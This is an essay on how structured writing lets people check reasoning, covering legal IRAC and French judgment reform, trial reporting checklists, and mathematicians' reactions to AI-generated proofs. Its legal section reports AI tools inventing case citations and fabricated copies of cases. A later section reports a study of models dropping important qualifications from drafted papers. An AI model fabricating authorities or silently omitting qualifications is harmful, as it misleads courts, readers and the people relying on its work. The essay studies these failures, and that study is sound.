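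> *Issue.* Must a passenger buy tickets for live snails carried in a basket? *Rule.* Under the railway's regulations, any animal allowed on board must travel in a bag or basket, and the passenger must pay for its ticket. *Application.* The teacher brought twenty live snails on board in a basket. A snail is an animal. *Conclusion.* The teacher must buy twenty tickets.

The teacher can challenge any of these steps. He can ask to see the regulation, in case the inspector has left out an exemption or quoted an old version. He could dispute the facts, but in this case he accepts them. The weak point is "A snail is an animal". That is true in biology, but the inspector's conclusion follows only if the word "animal" in this regulation includes snails, and the teacher says the rule is meant for dogs, cats and perhaps rabbits. He could also ask why the basket needs twenty tickets and not one.

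In the story, the inspector at first says only that these are the regulations, and she reveals how she reads the word "animal" only when the teacher objects. If she had written out the application as a separate step, he could have seen her reading from the start. But IRAC doesn't show which of them is right. The inspector can reply that the regulation makes no exceptions, and a court would have to choose between its wording and its likely purpose.

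### What a judgment has to contain

If a judge ruled for the inspector and simply ordered the teacher to pay, an appeal court would have no reasoning to examine. Many legal systems therefore require judges to give reasons. France did so in a law of August 1790, after the public had demanded it in the lists of grievances drawn up before the Revolution. The law divided a judgment into four parts: the names of the parties, the questions of fact and law, the established facts with the reasons for the decision, and the order itself. In Europe today, the duty to give reasons is part of the right to a fair trial. The duty has exceptions, and juries in England and the United States normally announce a verdict without explaining it.

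Judges also separate their findings of fact from their rulings on law, because appeal courts treat the two differently. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, an appeal court usually accepts the trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, but it decides questions of law afresh. The Cour de cassation rules only on the law. If our judge wrote only that "the snails needed tickets", an appeal court couldn't tell whether the decision rested on a finding that they were alive or on a reading of the word "animal".

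Later courts need to know which parts of a judgment bind them. Common-law lawyers distinguish the holding, or *ratio decidendi*, which is the legal ground for the decision, from passing remarks, or *obiter dicta*. If the judge adds that oysters on ice would count as food, a later court may ignore that as a passing remark, because nobody in the case had oysters and so neither side had a reason to argue the point. It is harder to tell whether the ruling covers a passenger with a goldfish. It does if the judge's ground was that "animal" has its biological meaning, but if the ground was that the basket took up a seat, a passenger with a small bowl can distinguish the case. The order to pay is the same on either ground, so a later court can tell which one the judge relied on only from the reasons.

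A pinpoint citation gives the page or paragraph of the earlier judgment that supports a statement, so an opponent can check that passage without reading the whole judgment. It can also influence what later readers take the holding to be. When the Cour de cassation began numbering its paragraphs, Hortala (2020), in *La réforme de la rédaction des décisions de la Cour de cassation*, welcomed the precision but warned that citing particular paragraphs could give them extra authority. This could create something close to common-law precedents, which French law has traditionally resisted.

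### How France's highest court changed its style

For about two centuries the Cour de cassation wrote each judgment as a single sentence, in which every paragraph began with *attendu que* ("whereas"). The court stated a legal principle, compared the lower court's decision with it, and upheld or quashed the decision. It rarely explained where the principle came from.

The judges had reasons for being brief. In its bulletin, the Cour de cassation (2009) described its technique as concise, precisely worded and logically rigorous. Some judges feared that longer reasons would weaken the court's authority, or commit it to statements that could have bad results in other cases. According to Matet (2022) in *Motivation des arrêts*, the proposal to drop *attendu que* met the most resistance at first.

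But even specialists had trouble with the old judgments. Writing as the court's president, Soulard concedes in *De la rédaction en style direct à la motivation enrichie* that legal scholars sometimes interpreted the same ruling in conflicting ways. The European Court of Human Rights, which reviews French decisions, remarked in 2019 and 2021 that fuller reasons would have helped it follow the French court's reasoning. Louvel (2019), an earlier president, complained in *Evoluer dans le mode de rédaction et de diffusion des arrêts* that the court had relied for too long on press releases and separate notes to explain its important decisions.

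Since 1 October 2019, the court's rules have called for ordinary sentences in numbered paragraphs, with separate headings for the facts and procedure, the grounds of appeal and the order. In important cases, the judges can also write what they call enriched reasons, which justify the principle itself. In these they may cite earlier rulings, explain how they interpreted a statute, or say why they rejected another solution. Soulard calls written reasons the best way to check that the reasoning is solid, but accepts that the court can't write them at length for every case because it has no system for filtering appeals. Matet puts the annual load at 18,000 civil and 8,000 criminal appeals.

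Hortala found that only 16% of the judgments issued between April 2019 and July 2020 used the new form, partly because judges were still finishing cases they had prepared under the old rules. The headings made it easier to tell an appellant's argument from the court's answer. However, some judges opened nearly every paragraph with "moreover" or "it follows that", which made the reasoning choppy, and one numbered paragraph contained only the words "En effet:" ("Indeed:").

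Hortala's most interesting example is a February 2020 ruling on unfair competition. The court explained that judges presume a victim has suffered harm because such harm can be hard to prove. It then allowed judges to set damages according to the offender's gain. Hortala objects that the second point doesn't follow from the first, and that the presumption covers every kind of unfair competition while the new way of setting damages covers only some. She blames the fuller reasons for disturbing the logic, but the fuller reasons also let her find the gap. A reader of an old-style judgment might never have seen it, because the judgment would have given only the resulting principle.

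A team led by Sébastien Pellé at the University of Toulouse later searched for judgments from October 2019 to the end of 2023 that went beyond the traditional reasons. They found 840 and judged that 403 of them had enriched reasons in the full sense. Many others cited an earlier ruling without explaining why it supported the result, which still leaves the reader to defer to authority. Enriched reasons had become the norm when the court overturned its own case law. In other cases, the team found that the court used them unevenly and that outsiders would find it hard to understand why it chose to use them. The court was also dismissing more appeals without giving specific reasons. The researchers classified judgments by their contents and did not test whether enriched reasons helped readers understand the judgments better or catch more mistakes.

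### Invented cases and misused ones

Lawyers who file AI-drafted documents have severely tested the citation convention. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Their filing cited at least six court decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations, according to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two lawyers submitted what they said were copies. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false citations. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had kept defending the cases instead of correcting the record.

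The convention made these inventions easy to expose. A legal citation identifies a single document, so if a careful search finds nothing, the reader has good reason to think the case is invented. The reader doesn't have to understand the argument or know the area of law. Opponents also have a motive to look, and courts sometimes order the lawyer who filed the false citations to pay them. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge made one lawyer pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations.

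The number of known cases has grown quickly. Charlotin's database held 116 in May 2025 (Willison, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) puts it at about 712 by the end of that year, and *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) counts 1,545 as of 4 June 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British list reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October. These figures don't measure how often AI invents citations. Charlotin mostly includes cases in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, so the total depends on how many lawyers use AI and how closely courts and opponents check.

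Courts have responded with warnings and new rules, but the problem has continued. In June 2025 the High Court in London warned lawyers that citing invented cases could lead to proceedings for contempt of court. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one US state changed its court rules in 2026 to require filings to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, apparently taken from an AI answer to an internet search (quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, 2026).

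Checking that an authority is "accurately cited" takes much more work than checking that it exists. In January 2026 the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware, told the court that the other side's brief contained invented quotations and invented legal propositions. The opposing lawyer admitted using AI and filed a correction the next day. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases, so the defendants had to write to the court again.

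A search for the case name would not catch an error like that, because the case is real. Somebody has to read the decision and compare it with the brief. A pinpoint citation makes this faster, but a reader who looks only at the cited paragraph may miss that it is a passing remark, or that the judge is summarising an argument before rejecting it. Charlotin records misrepresented authorities separately from fabricated ones, and lists four misrepresented and one fabricated in a British immigration case from November 2025. Software that retrieves real documents before answering may reduce fabrication without preventing misrepresentation. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools of that kind still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, although newer tools may do better. Model-written proofs also have citation problems, but there is no opposing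 lawyer to check their references.

### Asking models to use a legal structure

AI researchers have used IRAC both to instruct models and to grade them. In 2022, a team prompted GPT-3 to use IRAC and similar methods on Japanese legal questions, and got the best results on the task at the time, according to *LLMs for LLMs* (2025). GPT-3 was much weaker than current models, which often work through a problem in steps without being told to.

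*Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a small Chinese-language version of Llama 3's answers to legal questions with and without a reasoning template designed by people. With the template, the answers covered 54% of the expected IRAC elements, up from 47%. An overall score, apparently given by an AI judge, rose from 30 to 60. Because this score rose much more than coverage did, the judge may have partly rewarded answers for looking like legal analysis.

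The same researchers also let models choose their own steps before the analysis, and this improved the quality and coherence of the reasoning more than the human template did. Legal experts sorted the chosen steps and found that they consistently covered seven core elements of legal analysis, even though the models didn't have to follow a fixed order. This is some evidence against imposing a human template on how a model reasons, though the written argument could still follow one.

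Other results are harder to interpret. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports substantial gains in spotting issues and finding rules on a set of Malaysian contract problems, but its system combined IRAC with a database of legal knowledge, and the database may account for much of the improvement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) required every model to set out the applicable law, reasoning, case law and conclusion in separate fields so that the answers would be easy to score. Because all the models used the same template, the test can't show whether the template helped them.

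Structure probably helps the person marking the answers. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes a benchmark in which someone with legal training checks a model's application of a rule against a guide. The marker checks whether the answer misstates the rule and, separately, whether it draws inferences from the relevant facts or only states a result. An opposing lawyer does something similar. But these studies measured the models' answers. To find out whether IRAC helps lawyers check a model, researchers would need to give them the same faulty argument with and without the structure and compare how many faults they found.

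### Reasons written after the decision

Some lawyers doubt that written reasons show how a judge decided. Joseph Hutcheson, an American federal judge, wrote in 1929 that he brooded over a case until a hunch came to him, and then looked for legal grounds to support it. The French legal theorist Michel Troper, quoted by the Cour de cassation, argues that judges have a real choice, and that their reasons mask it by making the result seem dictated by law. If that is right, a clear and well-organised judgment could make readers trust a decision that the judge made for different reasons.

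The usual reply is that readers can test a stated reason even if it isn't the judge's real reason. If a bribed judge relies on a statute that doesn't apply, an appeal court can overturn the decision without learning about the bribe. Judges also sometimes change their minds when they try to draft an opinion and find that they can't support it. Once a judge has published a ground for a decision, lawyers can insist that courts apply it in later cases, where the result may be less welcome.

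This reply works well when the law allows only one answer, but less well when it allows several. The inspector could write equally respectable arguments for charging the teacher and for letting the snails travel free. If she charged him because she disliked him, her written reasons would still survive an appeal. Publishing the opposing view would at least show readers that she had a choice. Judges in common-law countries do this in dissenting opinions, and *Faut-il introduire l'opinion séparée à la Cour de cassation ?* (Martinel and Fouquet, 2025) considers whether the French court should allow something similar. Soulard expects critics to object that it would breach the secrecy of the judges' deliberations and weaken the authority of their decisions. Even a dissent wouldn't reveal the inspector's dislike of the teacher, which somebody could discover only by looking at how she treated other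 passengers with snails.

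## How scientific papers let others check a result

The reader of a scientific paper has to judge events they didn't witness, whereas a mathematical proof is all on the page and a lawyer can look up a cited case. Suppose a paper reports that a new cough syrup works. In the trial, 63% of the patients who finished a course of it recovered within a week, compared with 50% of those who took a placebo. The reader can check the arithmetic, but can't see what the researchers did, what they measured or what they left out.

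A useless syrup could produce that 63% in several ways. If the doctors enrolling patients knew who would get the syrup next, they may have steered healthier patients towards it. Hiding upcoming assignments from the doctors, called allocation concealment, prevents this. Patients may also have dropped out. Say 100 people started on the syrup and 100 on the placebo, and 50 in each group recovered. If 20 syrup patients quit because they weren't getting better, and the paper counts only the patients who finished, the syrup's recovery rate becomes 50 out of 80, or 63%. Or the researchers may have measured ten things, such as fever, sleep and coughing at night, and reported only the one that came out well. If the syrup does nothing and the measures are independent, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% significance test is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

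Trial reports have often left readers unable to rule these problems out. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016) cites a sample of 616 randomised trials from 2006. Three quarters of the reports did not explain how the researchers concealed the allocation, and 47% did not define the primary outcome, the main measure for judging the treatment.

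### Boyle's absent readers

In 1660, Robert Boyle published his experiments with an air pump, a machine that removed most of the air from a glass vessel. Hardly anyone could repeat them, because the pump was expensive and unreliable. In *Pump and Circumstance*, Shapin (1984) could trace fewer than ten pumps in the decade after the invention. Boyle performed some experiments before an audience and named his most distinguished witnesses in print, but most of his readers had not been there.

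Robert Boyle described his air-pump experiments at great length for readers who had not seen them, warning that he would be "somewhat prolix". Shapin calls this "virtual witnessing", because the report gives readers such a detailed picture of the experiment that they don't need to watch or repeat it. Boyle's engravings showed the actual machine, including its shadows, and one showed a dead mouse inside the vessel. He also described failed experiments and admitted that the pump often leaked, partly to reassure beginners and partly to show that he wasn't hiding inconvenient results.

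Robert Boyle clearly separated his experiments from his explanations of them. He confidently stated what had happened, but hedged the causes with "perhaps" and "it is not improbable". A reader could accept the facts and reject the theory. When Thomas Hobbes attacked his whole method, Boyle could answer that Hobbes had not denied any of the facts.

Virtual witnessing still depends on trust. Shapin points out that Boyle had to select which circumstances to report, and that his readers gave more credit to Oxford professors than to Oxfordshire peasants. Boyle was also helped by being widely known as the son of an earl. An invented experiment can be described in as much detail as a real one. Smith (1990), in *Journalology*, recalls the medical researcher John Darsee, who fabricated data and published them in several papers with distinguished co-authors. The surest check on such a report is to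 repeat the experiment, but Boyle admitted that few people managed it. After five or six years he had heard of only one or two other pumps that were fit to work.

### The standard order and Medawar's objection

For a long time scientists had no standard way to arrange a paper. Smith quotes a surgeon who opened an 1841 case report by describing his patient as "a stout good looking woman of lymphatic temperament". In the 1940s, articles in the *British Medical Journal* began to follow the order of introduction, methods, results and discussion, known as IMRAD. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill said the four parts answer a reader's questions: why did you start, what did you do, what did you find, and what does it mean?

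*The introduction, methods, results, and discussion (IMRAD) structure* (Sollaci and Pereira, 2004) traced the spread of this format through 1,297 articles from four leading medical journals, sampled at five-year intervals from 1935 to 1985. None of the 1935 articles had the full set of headings. The share that did was about 20% in 1955 and passed 80% in the 1970s. By 1985, all four journals used only this format for original research.

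They found no definite reason for the change. Physicists had already adopted the format, and medical editors insisted on it to help readers and referees. It also suits people who consult a paper without reading all of it. A reader who wants to know how many patients dropped out of the syrup trial knows where to look, and will notice if the number is missing. But headings don't guarantee that each section contains what it should. In the early articles, information that now has a fixed place was often absent or scattered across several sections.

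In the BBC talk *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist and Nobel laureate Medawar (1964) argued that it is, because its standard order misrepresents how scientists think, though he did not accuse them of misreporting facts. He said that authors pretend in the results section to have collected facts with an empty mind, then pretend in the discussion to wonder whether the facts mean anything. In his view, a scientist starts with a guess, which determines what experiments to do and which observations are relevant. He wanted authors to move the discussion to the front.

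The usual reply is that authors write a paper so that others can test the result, and that the story of the discovery is separate. Medawar's own philosophy supports this, because he held that having an idea and testing it are different acts and that only the testing follows strict logic. If so, a reader can ignore how the researchers thought of the syrup, just as the reader of a proof can ignore the mathematician's scratch paper. Smith concedes that Medawar was right, but defends the format because authors and readers both understand it, and adds that describing science as it happens takes literary skill.

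I think the reply fails in one respect, which has no real counterpart in mathematics.

The evidence is stronger if the researchers chose their measure before they saw their data. A useless syrup had a 5% chance of passing the test if they chose night-time coughing in advance, but about a 40% chance if they picked it from ten measures afterwards. A paper in the standard order can look the same in both cases. Smith observes that the format implies a planned study, which makes it a good model for authors, but it can mislead readers when there was no plan.

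### Preregistration

Researchers can show that they had a plan by preregistering it. Before collecting any data, they deposit a dated public record of their main outcome and planned analysis, which readers can later compare with the paper. Leading medical journals have required registration of clinical trials since 2005. Some journals accept a paper based on its protocol, before anyone knows the results. This idea already had advocates when Smith wrote in 1990.

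Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 on large trials funded by the US heart, lung and blood institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Registration may have stopped researchers from picking favourable outcomes, although treatments and trial methods also changed.

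A trial's public plan exposes a switched outcome only if someone compares the plan with the published paper. Ben Goldacre and colleagues did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals, and reported in 2019 that 58 of the trials had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. They sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

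### Checklists for trial reports

In 1996, medical researchers and editors also published a list of what a trial report should contain, called CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which they have since revised three times. The latest version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items and a diagram of how many participants entered the trial, left it and were included in the analysis. The diagram would reveal the 20 patients missing from the syrup trial. The guideline opens with a remark by the statistician Douglas Altman that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done".

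The 2025 revision followed a survey of 317 people, most of them specialists in research methods, and a meeting of 30 experts. It groups registration, access to the protocol and data sharing in a new section on open science. Authors now have to report and explain important changes after the trial began, including any outcomes or analyses they had not planned. New items cover how the researchers looked for harms, how they handled missing data and what treatment the patients actually received.

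Trials in journals that endorse CONSORT tend to have fuller reports. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reports in endorsing journals were more complete than those in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, and the difference was statistically significant on five. They were 81% more likely to describe allocation concealment adequately. But none of the evaluations was a randomised experiment, so the difference may reflect more careful authors or editors at the endorsing journals. Three of the review's five authors belonged to CONSORT's executive group.

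Randomised experiments have been less encouraging. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues gave some authors who were revising their papers a checklist customised to their trial. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested asking authors to complete a similar checklist, ARRIVE, for animal studies. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, emailed peer reviewers a list of ten important items to look for, in one experiment on trial results and another on trial protocols.

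| What the researchers tried | Papers analysed | With the intervention | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customised checklist for authors | 197 | 51% of items reported | 47% |
| Request for an animal-research checklist | 672 | No paper fully compliant | No paper fully compliant |
| Reminder to reviewers of trial results | 243 | 69.3% of items reported | 66.6% |
| Reminder to reviewers of trial protocols | 178 | 46.1% of items reported | 45.6% |

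All three differences in percentages are small enough to be due to chance. In the animal studies, only one of 38 more detailed items improved. Reporting of how the animals were kept rose from 52% to 74%. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, tested a template for writing the paper with the guidance built in, and found no reliable evidence that it helped.

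One likely explanation is that authors can complete a checklist without changing the paper. In the animal study, nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. According to *Enhancing reporting through structure*, editors and reviewers often overlook submitted checklists, but involving a CONSORT expert in peer review has shown a benefit. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) tested such an expert evaluation on only 24 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*.

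### Do fuller reports lead to more errors being found?

These experiments measured whether information was present, not how many errors readers found by using it. A trial report can also satisfy much of CONSORT while describing a poor method. For example, authors who state that they did not conceal the allocation have fully reported that item.

In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a trial each checked one manuscript with a CONSORT-based tool, after some online training. They correctly judged an average of 6.39 of nine aspects of the report, against 5.03 for the journals' usual reviewers. One aspect was whether the authors had switched the primary outcome, which is a real fault, but the other eight concerned missing information.

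Smith describes an earlier study in which Martin Gardner and Jane Bond followed 45 papers through statistical review at the *British Medical Journal* in 1988. The statisticians worked from a checklist of precise questions. They considered five of the papers acceptable on submission and 38 acceptable by publication. This shows that experts with a checklist can get faults corrected. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the checklist contributed. In experiments where researchers planted errors in manuscripts, reviewers missed many of them.

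Complete reporting makes some errors possible to find. The abstract of Hair and colleagues' paper gives the number of accepted manuscripts as 762, but the sizes it gives for the two groups, 340 and 332, add up to 672. Somebody probably transposed two digits, and a reader could not have noticed if the abstract had given only the total. Their published protocol makes a more important check possible. They disclose that they dropped six of their 108 scoring questions after collecting the data but before they knew which manuscripts were in which group, so a reader can judge whether the change could have biased the result.

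### What AI models do with qualifications

AI systems now analyse results and draft papers about them, so they also determine which qualifications appear beside a result. *Editorial routing shapes how computational results are qualified in AI-assisted scientific writing* (Kim, 2026) tests how an ordinary instruction about where to put supporting detail affects which ones appear there.

The main test used computer simulations of how readily a porous material takes up water. Kim ran them with twelve reasonable combinations of settings, and the highest prediction was about eighty times the lowest. The draft paper reported only one combination, S5, which came closest to the experimental measurement. Nothing else distinguished S5 from the other combinations, so the match is weak evidence that its settings are right. Readers need to know how widely the other predictions varied.

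Kim gave the models all twelve results and asked for a sentence of at most 25 words naming the settings behind the reported value, along with a note for the research group's repository. In half of the sessions compared here, the instructions also said that the detailed comparison belonged in the repository. They did not forbid a brief qualification in the paper. These two invented sentences illustrate the difference that Kim was looking for:

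A paper may state only that its reported value uses parameter set S5 and leave the comparison with other sets in the group repository. It may instead state in the text that S5 was the closest to experiment of twelve sets whose predictions span an eightyfold range.

Without the extra instruction, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 each included a numerical qualification in the paper in all 30 sessions. With the instruction, Opus included one in 23 sessions and Sonnet in none. Sonnet still put a qualification in the repository in 29 of the 30 sessions, but someone reading only the paper would not have seen it. The paper also had no warning in words that the predictions disagreed.

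Where the instructions sent the comparison made a large difference. When they sent it to the paper's supplementary information, Sonnet kept a qualification in 13 of 30 sentences, and when they sent it to the model's own working notes, it kept one in 28. What readers can see doesn't explain this, because they can read supplementary information but not private notes. Telling Sonnet that the repository was public made no difference.

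Sonnet still included no qualifications when given a general request to "Be accurate and complete". Kim then tried a specific rule, telling the models to put any qualification that changes how to read a value beside that value in the paper. Sonnet included one in 25 of 30 sentences, and Opus in all 30. The rule was longer than the general request, which may have contributed to the improvement. Kim did not test whether the rule would make models add qualifications to results that don't need them.

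The effect was much weaker in longer texts. In paragraphs of up to 120 words, the models always included some numerical qualification. But Sonnet summarised the variation across all twelve settings in 24 of 30 paragraphs with the repository instruction, compared with all 30 without it. The specific rule did not help. In a second test, with invented chemical data, the instruction cut the number of qualified sentences from 22 to 1 for Sonnet and from 12 to 4 for Opus.

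Kim calls the experiments exploratory. They covered only one company's models and short texts, and used automated checks instead of independent human scoring. No human authors took the test, and some might also have read the instruction as a request to leave the comparison out of the paper. The results therefore show only that a qualification can disappear from a paper while every statement in it remains true, not that models are worse than people at keeping qualifications.

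Models can also drop qualifications when they summarise other people's papers. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, whose 2025 study Kim cites, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Many summaries turned a finding about the patients in one study into a general claim about a treatment, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of such a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in people's. Those models are now well out of date, but Kim also found that a general request for accuracy failed with Sonnet 5.

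Some qualifications depend on provenance, the record of where a number came from. Kim's experimental value was an estimate from the first part of a published curve, and Kim noted that it changes by about 25% if the slope is calculated between different points. The models had no way of knowing this because the documents they received did not mention it, so a rule about where to put qualifications could not have led them to include it in the paper.

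## The case for training models to keep the conventions

Suppose two models prove the same theorem correctly. One writes the proof as a mathematician would, giving an overview and citing a named result for each step, while the other uses its own order and notation. On the view set out here, the first proof is worth more because people can check it, use it and learn from it more easily. Developers should therefore reward models for writing that way.

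Few authors defend this whole position. Most of its parts come from mathematicians responding to the rush of AI proofs in 2026, who mainly discuss how companies and colleagues should publish results. The claim that developers should change how they train models is mostly an inference from these arguments.

### Tao's five stages

Terence Tao made the fullest argument about what a correct proof can still lack in a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, which he published in August. Tao asks what mathematicians want from solving problems. The simplest answer is as many solutions as possible, but he keeps finding ways to meet that goal without achieving much, and each one leads him to add a stage:

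| Stage | Why mathematicians can't stop there | What piles up next |
|---|---|---|
| Generate a proof | It may be wrong | Proofs that nobody has verified |
| Verify it | Nobody may understand it | Verified proofs with no readable write-up |
| Communicate it clearly | Colleagues may never absorb or use it | Readable papers waiting for volunteer referees |
| Have the community digest and accept it | It may stay in its first, awkward form | Published results that nobody has worked into the theory |
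| Make it part of the definitive theory | This is the last stage | |

Tao calls the last stage canonicalization. Mathematicians restate the result at its natural level of generality, replace the first proof with the right one, and teach it from textbooks. He considers this stage the slowest, and also the most valuable because many applications become possible only afterwards. An example from Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* suggests why it takes so much work. Bessis recalls a theorem that was easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions, but the hard part was finding the framework that made it easy.

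In the past, mathematicians could count solved problems and leave the other stages unstated, because whoever solved a hard problem usually developed a new technique that others then learned and taught. Tao expects AI to weaken this connection. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good when people make it a target, and notes that AI companies have a financial motive to target solved problems. Mathematics would then move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", while its journals, prizes and hiring rules are still designed for scarcity.

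Writing conventions mostly affect the middle stages. Tao complains that AI proofs often don't relate a result to earlier work or give the overview a reader needs to decide whether to keep reading. A model trained to do both would write proofs that are easier to communicate and would save referees some time. It could do much less about acceptance, which Tao thinks authors and their tools can't produce by themselves.

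Tao addresses his advice to mathematicians. He thinks they should give less credit for being first and more for explaining and refereeing. His rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would consider even a computer-verified proof incomplete if no human could explain it.

### Scarce readers and a shared form

The backlog that Tao predicted arrived within weeks. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that an internal model, which the company had begun training on 28 August, had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. In October OpenAI released 722 papers in a single day, according to Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT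 Pro thinking, whereas a specialist may need weeks to check a research paper. Scientific American reported that journal editors were already receiving more AI proofs than they could vet.

Only some people can do this checking. Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026), in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to find proofs in Banach space theory, a branch of analysis. They chose that field because somebody had to verify the output, and only a person who knows the field's definitions and literature can do that. The checker reads the proof, confirms that the conditions of every cited result hold, compares the claim with the original problem, and rewrites the argument clearly. In their project, people did all of this work.

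A shared form makes reasoning quicker to check. Suppose a proof needs the fact that an infinite series of continuous functions has a continuous sum. If the model cites the standard theorem, a referee knows to look for uniform convergence. If the model derives the fact from scratch in its own notation, the referee has to follow every inequality to see whether the number of terms needed for a given accuracy depends on $x$. Both versions may be correct, but the second takes longer to confirm, and although the model writes the proof only once, every reader who checks it spends that extra time.

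Fixed citation forms and standard headings similarly save work for courts and journals. Libraries of results also need common definitions. Some mathematicians count 0 as a natural number and others don't, so anyone who combines theorems from two papers has to know which meaning each author used. A model that made up new definitions for every proof would create many more such problems.

In October 2026, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard for a summit on AI and mathematical research. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends curated, connected repositories of mathematics and reusable formal proof libraries guided by subject experts. It also recommends new formats for databases and interactive work, so a shared form need not be the present journal article.

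### Readers who depend on the author

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, MIT mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) uses Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture to show that a proof in an unfamiliar style can contribute little even if it is right. Cohn assumes for the sake of argument that the proof is valid. Other mathematicians still can't follow it, so it has had little of the influence that a proof of abc should have. Cohn concludes that an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all".

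Cohn thinks current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining their solutions, which are often messy, poorly motivated and full of needless calculation. People's early drafts can be just as bad, but mathematicians try hard to improve them.

A reader who can't follow a text has to ask its author, as Thurston's colleagues and Wiles's referee could. But OpenAI released its October papers before the model that produced the results, so outsiders could not question the model. Even with access, a reader who asks a model to explain its own proof is relying on the system whose work they wanted to check. The company may also change or withdraw the model. A proof in conventional form makes its readers less dependent on the model and the company.

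### The Leiden Declaration and the Fields Medallists' letter

Many mathematicians object to this kind of dependence. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, June 2026) lists values that its working group wants the field to preserve. One is that anybody can verify an argument independently, and that in principle "no proprietary knowledge or equipment should be required" to understand it. The declaration grew out of a 2025 conference in Leiden, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. The declaration's *Signatories* page lists 4,487 names.

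The working group warns that AI can produce wrong arguments that are hard to tell from correct ones, and that models often fail to cite the work they draw on. It asks authors who use AI to help reviewers by giving precise and complete references and, where feasible, formal proofs. It also suggests that mathematical organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments that automated tools produce. Most of these conventions show a checker what supports each step, but the group makes human authors responsible for meeting them. It also asks that companies' collaborations with mathematicians meet the standards it expects of colleagues. A developer could take that as a reason to train models to cite properly, though the declaration doesn't recommend this.

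Bachman objects in *The Leiden Declaration* that the recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values. The same objection applies to defending every writing convention, since some began as matters of taste.

In September, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao and Scholze, published a letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics a week earlier. The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook.

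The medallists complain that AI solutions often appear in a rush, "leaving no time for a proper writeup", for isolating the new ideas or for citing earlier work. They warn that "the crucial human transmission chain" will be lost if no mathematicians are willing to develop those ideas. The letter had more than 7,000 signatures a week later, according to *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

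Training models to write conventionally would address only part of this complaint. A model might produce an excellent write-up with references in minutes, but mathematicians would still need years to absorb hundreds of such write-ups.

In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026), Martin Hairer explains that OpenAI's response to the letter prompted nine researchers to form an independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Hairer had signed the letter, while another member, Timothy Gowers, had published *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026). The group asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) starts from the norm that authors should understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it.

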